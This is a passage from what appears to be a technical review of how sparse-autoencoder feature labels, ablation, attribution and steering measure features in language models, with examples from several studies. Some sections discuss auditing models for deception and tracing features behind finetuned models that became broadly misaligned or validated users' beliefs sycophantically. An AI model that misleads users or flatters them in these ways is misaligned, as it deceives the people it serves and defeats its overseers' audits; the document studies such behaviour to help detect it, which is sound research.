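where $v_1$ is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread at random over $n$ other directions. Each of those directions gets a component with a typical size of $b/\sqrt{n}$. If the dictionary has one feature for each direction, a sparsity penalty of weight $\lambda$ sets every component smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero and shrinks the others by $\lambda/2$.

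Take $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 1$ and $n = 100$. The cue and the varying part are then about equally large overall. The cue has size 1, so it shrinks to 0.5 but survives. The components of the varying part have a typical size of 0.1, and a component would have to be five times that size to survive. Practically none are, so the SAE keeps the cue and loses the rest. This idealised calculation covers the encoding step and doesn't model how an SAE trains, but it shows that a sparsity penalty can favour a simple cue even when the dictionary has every direction it needs.

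The study is strong evidence against labeling a feature "reasoning" just because it is more active on reasoning text, but weaker evidence about how many of the features are unrelated to reasoning. The insertion test measures whether activation rises compared with ordinary text, so a feature could count as responding while staying well below its level on real reasoning. Taking the largest effect from several methods also raises the counts. The search for counterexamples is demanding, and the result of zero out of 248 would be easier to interpret alongside the same search on features with uncontroversial labels, such as the Arabic-script feature. The researchers add that a model could represent reasoning across many features, in which case no single feature would pass.

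An auditor looking for deception could make the same mistake. Stories about liars are full of words like "secretly" and "pretended". A feature that fires on those words would have convincing top examples and would stand out in a comparison between deceptive and honest text. But it might not fire when an assistant misleads someone in plain, polite language. The auditor could detect this problem by inserting the words into harmless text and removing them from deceptive text.

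### Responding to something that isn't there

Some units are active partly because a concept is missing, so adding the concept to the input lowers their activation. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) call this an *encoded absence* in *What is Missing?*. A network can produce one with a positive connection from concept A and a negative connection from concept B, so that the unit is most active when A is present and B is not. In an image classifier, for example, the evidence for an Irish setter could include the lack of a snout typical of other breeds.

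The strongest examples are almost certain to leave out the conditions that stop a feature from firing. Suppose a feature fires on factual claims unless the text has already named a source. Its top examples would all be factual claims, so "factual claims" would be a natural label. The examples would contain no named sources, but they would also contain no recipes or train timetables, and a reader couldn't tell from them which of these omissions mattered.

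Hesse and colleagues tested for encoded absences in three image classifiers. For each unit in the last layer before the classification step, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch from one of its least-activating images into a corner of each. In VGG19, average activation fell from 2.98 to 0.94 with these patches and to 2.68 with random ones. In ResNet-50, it fell from 0.18 to 0.03 with the chosen patches and to 0.16 with random ones. The effect was smaller in a vision transformer, where activation fell from −0.14 to −0.24 with the chosen patches and to −0.18 with random ones. In the cases the researchers examined closely, units often responded to one class and were suppressed by features of closely related classes, such as another breed of dog.

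They left language models to future work, so it isn't known how common encoded absences are among SAE features. The encoder allows them. Because ReLU replaces negative values with zero, a concept that strongly suppresses a feature looks the same in the recorded activations as one that has no effect on it. To find suppressing concepts, an auditor would have to look at the texts with the lowest pre-ReLU values, or add candidate concepts to the strongest examples and see whether the activation falls. TopK SAEs can also produce a similar effect on their own, because a feature can fire only when few enough other features have higher values.

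### Failures in the dictionary and in the explainer

When a label doesn't fit its feature, the remedy depends on where the fault arose. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool that helps people sort features by the source of the fault. They tried it on a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma 2 9B. Each feature had 20 examples, drawn evenly from four bands of activation strength, and labels from three explainers. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours sorting features by hand, and a classifier trained on their decisions sorted the rest.

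| Category | What goes wrong | Where it arises | Features, across the three researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | Nothing: the labels fit the examples | – | 7,319–8,403 |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | Dictionary | 18–57 |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | Dictionary | 7,123–7,613 |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a shared surface pattern, such as part of a word | Explainer | 70–1,187 |
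| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | Explainer | 243–731 |

By this count, most failures arise in the dictionary, and a better explainer would fix only a minority of them. The exact numbers are much less certain, because the researchers labelled only 85 to 106 features each by hand. Kim and colleagues compared the labels with a reference set of 233 features, which one of them labelled with help from an AI model. They used macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each category equal weight and has a maximum of 1. The three researchers' combined labels scored 0.62, while the labels that the classifiers filled in scored between 0.23 and 0.29. Still, noisy activation outnumbered the two types of explainer failure by 61 to 20 in the hand labels, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on the classifiers, although the hand-labelled features weren't a random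 sample.

The tool also shows that automated scores can mislead. When Kim and colleagues replaced the researchers' judgement with simple score thresholds, the thresholds classified 58% of the noisy features in the reference set as well explained.

Of the problems above, low sensitivity is a fault in the dictionary. *DECODE* can catch it only when another feature covers the gap. For example, one researcher found a feature that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Each label fitted its own examples, so the researcher saw the gap only after comparing the two features. The "reasoning" label on a feature that fires on "We are given" is a fault in the explanation, since the phrase is visible in the examples.

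Corpus dependence and encoded absences don't fit either heading. Corpus dependence comes from the researcher's choice of text, and an encoded absence can correctly reflect what the model computes. Both can leave a feature with coherent examples and a label that matches them, so *DECODE* would class the feature as well-explained. An auditor has to run the model on a different corpus to find corpus dependence, and on the same examples with something added to find encoded absences.

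## How a feature's effect on the output is measured

An accurate label still only describes when a feature fires. Measuring what it does to the output takes ablation, attribution or steering.

### Ablation, attribution and steering

All three methods need a number, $F(x)$, that summarises the output. Here $x$ is again the list of activations that the SAE reads. A common choice is the difference between two *logits*, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For a question about a state capital, $F$ could be the logit for "Sacramento" minus the logit for "Albany".

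Setting feature $i$ to a new value $a$ replaces $x$ with

$$x' = x + (a - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

The other features and the part of $x$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct stay unchanged. Otherwise, the result would mix the feature's effect with the SAE's errors.

Ablation sets $a$ to zero. The feature's effect is then

$$\text{Ablation}_i = F(x) - F(x - f_i(x)\, d_i)$$

A positive result means that the feature was raising $F$. A variant called *mean ablation* sets $a$ to the feature's average activation instead, so it measures the effect of the feature being more or less active than usual. Each ablation needs its own run through the later layers, so testing all of the hundreds of features active on every token takes a lot of compute.

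Attribution estimates all of these effects at once. The gradient $\nabla F(x)$ lists how fast $F$ changes as each number in $x$ increases. Its product with $d_i$ is the rate at which $F$ changes as feature $i$ becomes more active, and multiplying by the feature's actual activation gives

$$\text{Attribution}_i = f_i(x)\,(\nabla F(x) \cdot d_i)$$

One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every feature. In the "apologies" example, $d_i \cdot u$ covered only the feature's direct effect on a word. The gradient also covers effects through later layers.

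Suppose one feature has an activation of 8 and a gradient-times-direction of 0.01, while another has an activation of 2 and a gradient-times-direction of 0.5. The first feature is four times as active, but it contributes only 8 × 0.01 = 0.08 to the output, while the second contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1.0.

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant as the feature's activation falls to zero. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that this fails on the flat part of an S-shaped curve. For example, let $F = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and suppose a single feature supplies all of $z = 8$. The curve is nearly flat there, so the attribution is only about 0.003. But ablating the feature takes $z$ to zero and $F$ from almost 1 to 0.5, so the true effect is about 0.5. Integrated gradients corrects for this by averaging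 the gradient at several points between zero and the feature's actual activation, which takes more computation.

Steering sets $a$ to a value the researcher chooses. Templeton and colleagues held the feature at that value on every token and read what Claude wrote. They typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum activation. They usually had to go outside the observed range, and they suspected this was because they were changing one feature without changing the related features that would normally fire with it. At extremes such as 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down and might repeat one token indefinitely. Negative values push $x$ opposite to $d_i$, which the feature never does by itself.

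Ablation measures how much a feature contributed to the output on a particular text, and attribution estimates that contribution. Steering measures how pushing the model's activations along the feature's direction changes the output. If the second feature in the example above had an activation of zero, its attribution would also be zero, but steering with it could still change the output a lot.

### Strong firings and strongly active features

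*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) repeats the common view that a feature's low activations are less important than its high ones. This is reasonable when comparing activations of one feature, but it isn't guaranteed, because the gradient depends on the context. A feature could activate strongly where the model is already certain of its answer, and weakly where a small change in the activation would change the answer.

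An auditor who lists the most active features on a suspicious answer is also comparing different features on the same prompt. Each feature has its own gradient-times-direction, and in the example above these values differed enough that ranking the features by effect gave the reverse of their order by activation.

### The Kobe Bryant prompt

Templeton and colleagues made this second comparison in their Kobe Bryant example. The full prompt was "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Claude 3 Sonnet knew the answer, Sacramento. Its most likely wrong answer, among capitals that are a single token, was Albany. The researchers ablated every active feature and measured the change in the logit difference between the two cities. The five features with the largest effects were for:

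- Kobe Bryant
- California
- capitals
- Los Angeles
- the Los Angeles Lakers

These look like the facts someone would use to work out the answer. Attribution ranked the same five features at the top, in a slightly different order. Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten most active features.

The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation, the California feature 97th, and the Los Angeles feature 162nd. An auditor who read the labels of only the 50 most active features would have missed all three.

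To check whether the features mattered just because they were related to basketball or California, the researchers asked the model for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, with "Boston" as the answer. The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as expected if the effects depend on the question.

In another prompt, John said he wanted to be alone, and the model had to complete "John feels" with "sad" or "happy". The features with the largest effects were for wanting to be alone and for sadness. The feature for wanting to be alone also ranked first by average activation, once the researchers ignored features that fire on the token that starts the text. But the next two features in that ranking responded to the "be" in phrases like "want to be" and to the word "alone". Across this prompt and the first Bryant prompt,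 attribution correlated with ablation effects at about 0.81, compared with 0.12 for activation.

The researchers call the Bryant example "somewhat cherry-picked". With other baseline tokens, attribution and ablation sometimes found features broadly related to trivia or geography. On some other prompts, they mostly found features for the input or the output, with no interesting steps in between. These results are a good reason not to expect such a neat chain of reasoning in an ordinary audit. They do less to weaken the case for attribution over activation, although two prompts are too few to show how large the advantage usually is.

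Attribution can also correct a misreading of a feature's label. In the same work, a user asked Claude how to make methamphetamine, and the reply began with "I". The feature with the highest attribution for the next word, "cannot", was one that fires on descriptions of drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. Here the feature was contributing to a refusal, though an auditor might have assumed from those examples that it was pushing the model towards harmful answers.

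### How well attribution predicts real effects

Researchers often select features whose activations vary with a behaviour, and then steer or ablate them. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show how this can go wrong, using the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature ranked first by a measure of statistical importance barely changed that probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, even though this ablation changed the activations only a quarter as much as the first. Guo, Li and Chen chose the example after the fact to illustrate their point.

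They also prove that this kind of evidence generally can't settle what an intervention will do. Suppose every recorded activation $(x_1, x_2)$ has $x_2 = 0$. One model computes $F = x_1$ and another computes $F = x_1 + 5x_2$. Their outputs are identical on the recorded data, so any score based on that data is the same for both. But adding 1 to $x_2$ changes the output by 0 in the first model and by 5 in the second. In general, if an intervention moves the activations in a direction that the recorded data doesn't cover, the data alone can't determine the size or sign of its effect.

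This problem matters less to an auditor who has a large, varied corpus. Guo and colleagues analysed prompts in groups of at most eleven, and the differences between eleven points span at most ten dimensions. Nearly all of an average steering change therefore fell outside the dimensions their data covered. An auditor with access to the model's weights can also avoid the problem by computing the gradient.

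Gradients predicted the effects well in their experiments on four combinations of model and SAE. Where ablating a feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the sign in 91–97% of cases. A *linear probe*, here a regression of the output on the feature's activation, correctly predicted the sign in only 17–35%. This is worse than chance, probably in part because the probe used only the last token's activation and so predicted no change for features that fired only on earlier tokens. The researchers also ablated sets of features on new prompts. Sets selected by attribution had larger effects than those selected by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients.

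*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* reports less favourable results for attribution. On 1,000 random features from Gemma 2 2B, attribution had a rank correlation of 0.838 with exact *activation patching*, which replaces activations with those from another run. Among the top 5% of features, the correlation was above 0.95. The correlation was only 0.36 with zero ablation and 0.19 with mean ablation, and the 0.19 wasn't clearly different from zero. The study averaged the size of each feature's attribution over general text, whereas Templeton and colleagues measured effects on one specific answer at a time, which may explain some of the difference in results. It is safer to use attribution to make a shortlist and then ablate the features on it, as Templeton and colleagues often did.

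Agreement between attribution methods is not a substitute for ablation. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compared three methods that ranked features by their importance to a small neural network, which classified film reviews from GPT-2 small's features. The correlations between the rankings were 0.42 to 0.80. The researchers then steered each of 116 features in GPT-2 itself and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The correlation between a feature's importance and the size of this change was at most 0.28, and none of the methods reliably predicted the direction.

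However, the attribution methods were applied to the classifier, while the steering changed GPT-2. The two models could use different features, so the result is weak evidence against taking gradients through GPT-2. It is better evidence against running attribution on a separate classifier and assuming the results apply to the language model.

### Tracing misaligned answers

OpenAI's interpretability researchers had previously looked for the features behind a model's bad behaviour by comparing the model before and after finetuning. Their dictionaries typically had about two million features, too many to steer with them all, so they steered with each of the features whose activations had changed most to see if it affected the behaviour. They would never test a feature that caused the behaviour but whose activation had changed little.

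Dupre la Tour and Mossing replaced the first step with attribution. They took prompts that a misaligned model sometimes answered well and sometimes badly, and collected pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompt. For each answer, they scored feature $i$ on each token $t$ of the prompt:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((x_t - \bar{x}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the model's loss on the answer, and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over many prompts. The score has a minus sign because a lower loss means the answer is more likely. They averaged the scores over the prompt and subtracted the good answer's score from the bad answer's. The prompt's activations are the same for both answers, so the two scores differ only because of the gradients.

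The formula estimates the effect of mean ablation but uses $x_t \cdot d_i$ in place of the encoder's output. It can therefore attribute an effect to a feature on tokens where the encoder would have set that feature to zero.

The researchers tried the method on two models. They had finetuned the first to give inaccurate health information, and it had become misaligned more broadly. The second sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They used 35 pairs of answers from the first model and 148 from the second, and selected the top 100 features for each. They tried to steer the misaligned model away from the behaviour, and a separate aligned model towards it. In both cases, the 100 features selected by attribution included more that worked than the 100 selected by activation difference, and their average effect was larger.

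This is good evidence that the new method is better at finding features that can change the behaviour. It doesn't isolate the benefit of attribution, because the old method compared two models while the new one compared good and bad answers from one model. The results also don't confirm that the selected features produced the original bad answers, because steering only tests what a feature can do.

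The same feature ranked first for both models. Steering with it also increased each behaviour the most, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. GPT-5 described the feature's strongest-activating examples as long political arguments and emotionally charged public commentary, but described the results of steering with it as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". An auditor searching the labels for "deception" or "flattery" would probably have skipped a feature about political argument.

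### How often a feature fires

*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* used 20 SAEs of four designs to test whether features that fire more often are more likely to have large effects, which would be a reason for auditors to start with them. The overall rank correlation was 0.24, well below the researchers' target of 0.70. In three of the designs it was negative, between −0.70 and −0.10, so features that fired rarely were more likely to count as causal. In TopK SAEs it was +0.74, which the researchers attribute to the way the top-$k$ rule links how often a feature fires to how strongly it fires.

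Firing frequency is a poor guide to a feature's effect on the output unless the auditor knows how frequency behaves in the type of SAE being used. An auditor who leaves out rare features could easily exclude one involved in deceiving users.

The study doesn't establish how many features have a causal effect, because the researchers set the threshold so that 2% of the features in the smallest Gemma dictionary would count as causal. With the same threshold and a dictionary 64 times larger, the number of features that fired grew 15.6-fold, but the number that counted as causal grew only 4.35-fold. This suggests that most of the features a larger dictionary adds have little effect. But with a threshold one tenth as high, the number of causal features grew about 21-fold, so the conclusion depends heavily on the choice of threshold.

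### When an intervention misleads

Most steering experiments set a feature to values that it never reaches in ordinary use. One way to avoid this is to use activations from real prompts. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) took pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as a name. They removed some of the features active on the first prompt, added some of those active on the second, and compared the result with swapping in the second prompt's activations entirely. They tested this on GPT-2 small, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". SAE features gave less control over such completions than directions computed from labelled examples.

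Even realistic values can mislead. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, studied patching along a single direction $v$, where $v$ has length 1. The researcher takes the activations $x_B$ from prompt B and gives them the same component along $v$ as the activations $x_A$ from prompt A:

$$x_B' = x_B + (v \cdot x_A - v \cdot x_B)\, v$$

If the model's answer to B changes to the one it gave for A, this suggests that the model uses $v$ to tell the prompts apart.

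A small example shows why that can be wrong. Suppose that $x_A = (1, 0)$ and $x_B = (-1, 0)$, and that later layers ignore the first number and read only the second. The first number differs between the prompts but has no effect. The second could have an effect but is zero on both. Now patch along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The components along $v$ differ by $\sqrt{2}$, so

$$x_B' = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

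The second number is now 1, and the output changes. The patch has activated a *dormant pathway*, a route to the output that the model didn't use on either prompt. Patching either number separately would have had no effect.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small with sentences like the one about Mary and John. They searched the neurons of one layer for a direction that carried the order of the names. Patching along the one they found reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that provably has no effect on later computation, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching all of the layer's neurons at once slightly increased that preference, so the layer probably wasn't supplying the order of the names. They also replaced the layer's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with a strong effect.

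The problem didn't appear when the researchers repeated the search in the residual stream. Patching there reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to make the model prefer the wrong name on average. Removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the relevant later components lowered the reduction only to 127.5%. The researchers recommend working in places like the residual stream, which all the information has to pass through, and using other tests to confirm what a direction does.

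Many SAEs are trained on the residual stream, and they aren't trained to find directions that change a particular answer. Both facts make this illusion less likely. But an auditor who steers with thousands of features and keeps the one with the largest effect is also searching for such a direction, and should then check that the feature is active when the behaviour occurs naturally.

Ablation can overstate a feature's importance because of how the SAE splits activations into features. Many models produce *massive activations*, unusually large values in a few dimensions on certain tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that up to 99.9% of the variance in a model's activations can then lie along a single direction. Since a TopK SAE does not penalize large feature values, it can rebuild this direction from several features that each point only partly along it.

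Suppose the SAE has to produce $(100, 0)$, where the first number is the massive one. It could use two features with directions $(0.5, 0.87)$ and $(0.5, -0.87)$, each with an activation of 100. Their second components cancel. If a researcher ablates the first feature, the result is $(50, -87)$. The model now receives a large signal in the second dimension, which was originally zero, and its predictions get worse. Most of this damage comes from breaking the cancellation, so it doesn't show that the model was using the feature as a separate concept.

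The researchers confirmed this in four models by removing only the part of each top feature that lay outside the massive direction. This reproduced 88–100% of the average damage from ablating the whole feature.

A different training run can rebuild the same direction from different features, so the features at the top of an ablation ranking often don't recur. On average, 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. This pattern was strongest in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models. In two Gemma models, the top features were more likely than average to recur. The problem also didn't appear in SAEs with a standard sparsity penalty, so it is probably less of a concern for Templeton and colleagues' results, which used that type of SAE.

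The main fix is to remove the massive direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred, from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. If the SAE is already trained, an auditor can instead exclude from the ranking any features that point partly along the massive direction. This also solved the problem.

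## How well example-based labels predict a feature's effect

An auditor who searches a dictionary by label often treats each label as a prediction of how the feature affects the output. Researchers can test that prediction by intervening on the feature and comparing the result with the label. Labels written from the strongest-activating examples carry some information about effects, but labels written from outputs usually predict them better. The standard scores measure how well a label predicts when the feature fires, and they are a poor guide to which labels also predict effects.

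### High-scoring neuron labels

The first large test used the labels that Bills and colleagues had generated for GPT-2 XL neurons. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8. Even these labels gave many false positives (precision 0.64) and missed many real activations (recall 0.50).

Within this group, the simulation score did not help identify the accurate labels. Its correlation with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was −0.1. The narrow range of scores would weaken any correlation, but an auditor who trusts only high-scoring labels has to choose among labels in that same range.

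The study explains how a label can be half wrong and still get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation test used ten texts, five of the neuron's strongest and five random ones. The label fits the strongest texts, so the mistake will normally show up only if a random text contains "2001". If one text in 1,000 does, the probability of that is

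$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.005$$

The test would miss the mistake about 99.5% of the time. To catch such mistakes, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit each label, then checked whether the neuron fired on them.

They also tested whether the labels picked out neurons that the model uses. They gave GPT-2 XL simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb into the past tense, and replaced some neurons' activations with their activations on a different input. Suppose the prompt asks for the year after 2023, but the replacement activations come from a prompt about 2000. If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001.

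The researchers chose which neurons to replace in three ways: at random, by the scores of labels that mention the relevant concept, and by how closely each neuron's activation tracked the relevant words in the test inputs. Choosing by label worked about as well as choosing at random, though labels about numbers did somewhat better. Choosing by activation worked much better than either. Replacing a single neuron was never enough to change the model's answer in the expected way.

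The failure of single neurons is weak evidence against the labels, since a model may spread a concept over hundreds of neurons. The comparison with random choice is stronger evidence against them, because the groups were the same size. Choosing neurons by activation succeeded, which suggests that a neuron's inputs do contain information about its effects and that the labels and their scores lost much of it. But this method had an advantage, because it favoured neurons whose activations differed a lot between the test inputs, and a replacement changes those neurons most.

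### Labels made from outputs

SAE features might do better, since researchers train dictionaries partly to avoid the problems of neurons. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of labelling these features. One was the usual summary of the strongest examples, and the other two gave the language model information about the output.

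*Vocabulary projection* finds the tokens that a feature's decoder direction directly promotes or suppresses. It calculates

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d_i)$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into logits, and LayerNorm is the rescaling step that comes just before it. Each row of $W_U$ is the direction for one token. Apart from the rescaling, the formula therefore calculates the $d_i \cdot u$ of the "apologies" example for every token in the vocabulary. For that invented feature, the top of the list would contain "for" and "about" but not "sorry".

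To measure the effect by *token change*, the researchers set the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and recorded which tokens' logits changed most on average. Unlike the projection, this method includes effects that pass through later layers.

The tests covered labels for about 9,600 randomly chosen SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and for 2,560 neurons from a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions. For the input test, a language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first group.

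For the output test, the researchers steered with the feature on three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", at four strengths, and did the same with two other features chosen at random. A language model judge then read the label and picked which of the three sets of texts it matched. Guessing would be right one time in three. If each label either identified the right texts or left the judge guessing, a score of 50% would mean that only a quarter of the labels had identified them, because $0.25 + 0.75 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.5$.

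Averaged over layers, labels from examples did better than both kinds of output label on the input test and worse than both on the output test, with gaps as large as 15–30%. The same was true of a more elaborate method for the neurons, which wrote several labels from examples and kept the one with the best simulation score, a measure of how well a label predicts firing. Selecting labels this way improved their predictions of firing, but the output labels still described effects better.

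Token-change labels had a built-in advantage on the output test, because the researchers made and tested them with the same kind of intervention. Projection labels lacked this advantage but still did better than labels from examples. Like other steering tests, this one measured what a feature can do rather than what it usually contributes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the test as fairly noisy.

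Labels that combined both kinds of evidence did best, improving on the best single method by 6–10% in both tests on Gemma 2. EleutherAI had seen little gain from a similar combination, but it scored labels only on how well they predicted when a feature fires. Vocabulary projection takes a single matrix multiplication per feature, so an auditor could easily add it to every label in a dictionary. The projection can also suggest inputs that might activate features that seem never to fire.

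The researchers then compared the example label and the projection label for 100 features from Gemma Scope, Google's public set of SAEs for Gemma 2. They considered only labels that had passed both tests.

| Relation between the two labels | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar: both describe the same thing | 41% |
| Composition: each describes a different part of what the feature does | 23% |
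| Abstraction: the projection label is a broader version of the example label | 23% |
| Different: the labels have no clear relation | 13% |

One feature fires mainly on text about competition in business and finance, and it promotes the concept of war. These two labels differ but fit together, since they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". An auditor with only the example label would expect steering to produce text about business, and one with only the projection label might think the feature was about armed conflict.

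Mismatches make up 13% of this sample, or 59% if composition and abstraction count as mismatches. Both figures are below the 70.7% in *From Input to Output*, perhaps partly because the two studies count mismatches differently. The 13% is probably lower than the share in a whole dictionary, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues left out labels that had failed a test.

### Features that read and features that write

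Whether a feature's examples resemble its effects depends partly on its layer. Arad and colleagues measured this with two scores. Both start from $\ell$, the 20 tokens at the top of the feature's vocabulary projection. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens, $T$, that are also in $\ell$:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap \ell|}{|T|}$$

A feature that fires on "primary" and whose projection is also full of versions of "primary" has a high input score.

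To get the *output score*, the researchers gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and steered strongly with the feature. They took whichever token in $\ell$ then ranked highest among the model's predictions and calculated

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with steering minus $P$ without it. Because the vocabulary is so large, the part in brackets is close to 1 for any token near the top, so the score is mostly the probability that steering gives to one of the feature's own top tokens.

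They scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. Features in between mostly scored low on both. Across all layers, few features scored high on both.

Keeping only features with high output scores made steering more successful. Arad and colleagues counted how many times a feature's top tokens appeared in the steered text. The average was about 0.5–0.6 per text for all features and 1.1–1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Part of this gain came from choosing features in later layers, which averaged about 0.8 without any filter. Removing random sets of features instead made no significant difference.

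This test partly repeats the selection rule, because the output score and the count both reward a feature for producing its own top tokens. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test. It pairs concepts with SAE features and has a language model rate each steered answer for the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The overall score runs from 0 to 2. For the version of Gemma 2 9B that follows instructions, the results were:

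| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench originally reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement over the original AxBench results, but compared with their own rerun, the filter improved the score by a factor of about 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. Filtering also removes the concepts whose features fail, whereas the other methods' averages cover all concepts. The gain is still large enough to show that a feature can be matched to a concept and be a bad choice for producing it.

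A feature with a low output score can still affect the model, because the score measures only effects that appear in the feature's own top 20 tokens, straight after one short prompt. A feature that made an assistant more willing to mislead people, without favouring particular words, could easily score close to zero. So could an early-layer feature that works by changing what later layers compute. An auditor can therefore use the score to find features that promote certain words, but not to rule features out.

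### Label scores and success at steering

Auditors often drop features with low-scoring labels to keep a search manageable. Paulo and colleagues give a reason to be careful about this. They wrote a separate set of labels from the tokens that each feature made more probable, and scored those labels by intervention. The model wrote up to eight tokens with the feature amplified and up to eight without. A second model then estimated how probable the label was, given each text:

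$$S = \mathbb{E}[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{steered text})] - \mathbb{E}[\log p(\text{label} \mid \text{normal text})]$$

The score is positive if the steered text makes the label more probable. Almost any feature can have an obvious effect if it is steered strongly enough, so the strength was adjusted each time until the steering changed the model's next-token predictions by a fixed amount.

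In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, a feature's intervention score correlated slightly negatively with the fuzzing score of its ordinary label, so features whose firing was harder to describe were, on average, slightly easier to describe by their effects. One such feature makes the model write words related to reputation, but the researchers found no simple description of the texts that activate it. An auditor who discards features with low-scoring labels could miss one with a clear effect.

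The result doesn't directly test whether example labels predict effects, because the two scores are for different labels. The negative correlation also didn't appear in every layer. There was little correlation in early layers, probably because nearly all the intervention scores were low, or in layer 41, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared whole dictionaries by training 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they measured how accurately a language model could use the labels to predict when features fired, and how well a set of 100 features did on AxBench's steering test.

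Kendall's rank correlation between the SAEs' label scores and their steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. This means that the SAE with the better label score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, in the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token. It was not distinguishable from zero in SAEs with 160 or more active features, although each of these groups had only 15 SAEs.

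An auditor choosing between two dictionaries can therefore give a slight preference to the one with the better label score. But the study compared averages, so it doesn't show that the best-labelled features within a dictionary steer best. A dictionary could have good labels overall while its most steerable features had poor ones.

Wang and colleagues also proposed a way to pick features for steering without using labels. They amplified one feature and measured the change in how concentrated the model's next-token predictions were. With $p_j$ as the probability of the $j$-th most likely token, the quantity is

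$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_j$$

They kept the features that changed $C_k$ most, in either direction. This improved the steering scores on all three models:

| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in $C_k$ | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The improvements over the output score in this table are 41%, 37% and 13%, all below the 52.5% average the paper reports. The researchers also tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, which may have made the method look better than it is. But both selection rules beat no selection by a wide margin, and neither uses the feature's examples. An auditor who sees a large change in $C_k$ also knows only that the feature does something, not what it does.

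Wang and colleagues also compared each SAE's label score with its percentage improvement in steering from feature selection and found a correlation of −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that interpretability is irrelevant, or even harmful, among the features that steer best. The test doesn't establish this, because it measured how much each SAE improved, and an SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain. It also used a label score for the whole SAE. To support their conclusion, they would need to compare the label scores of the selected features with how well those features steer.

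### What near-random dictionaries score

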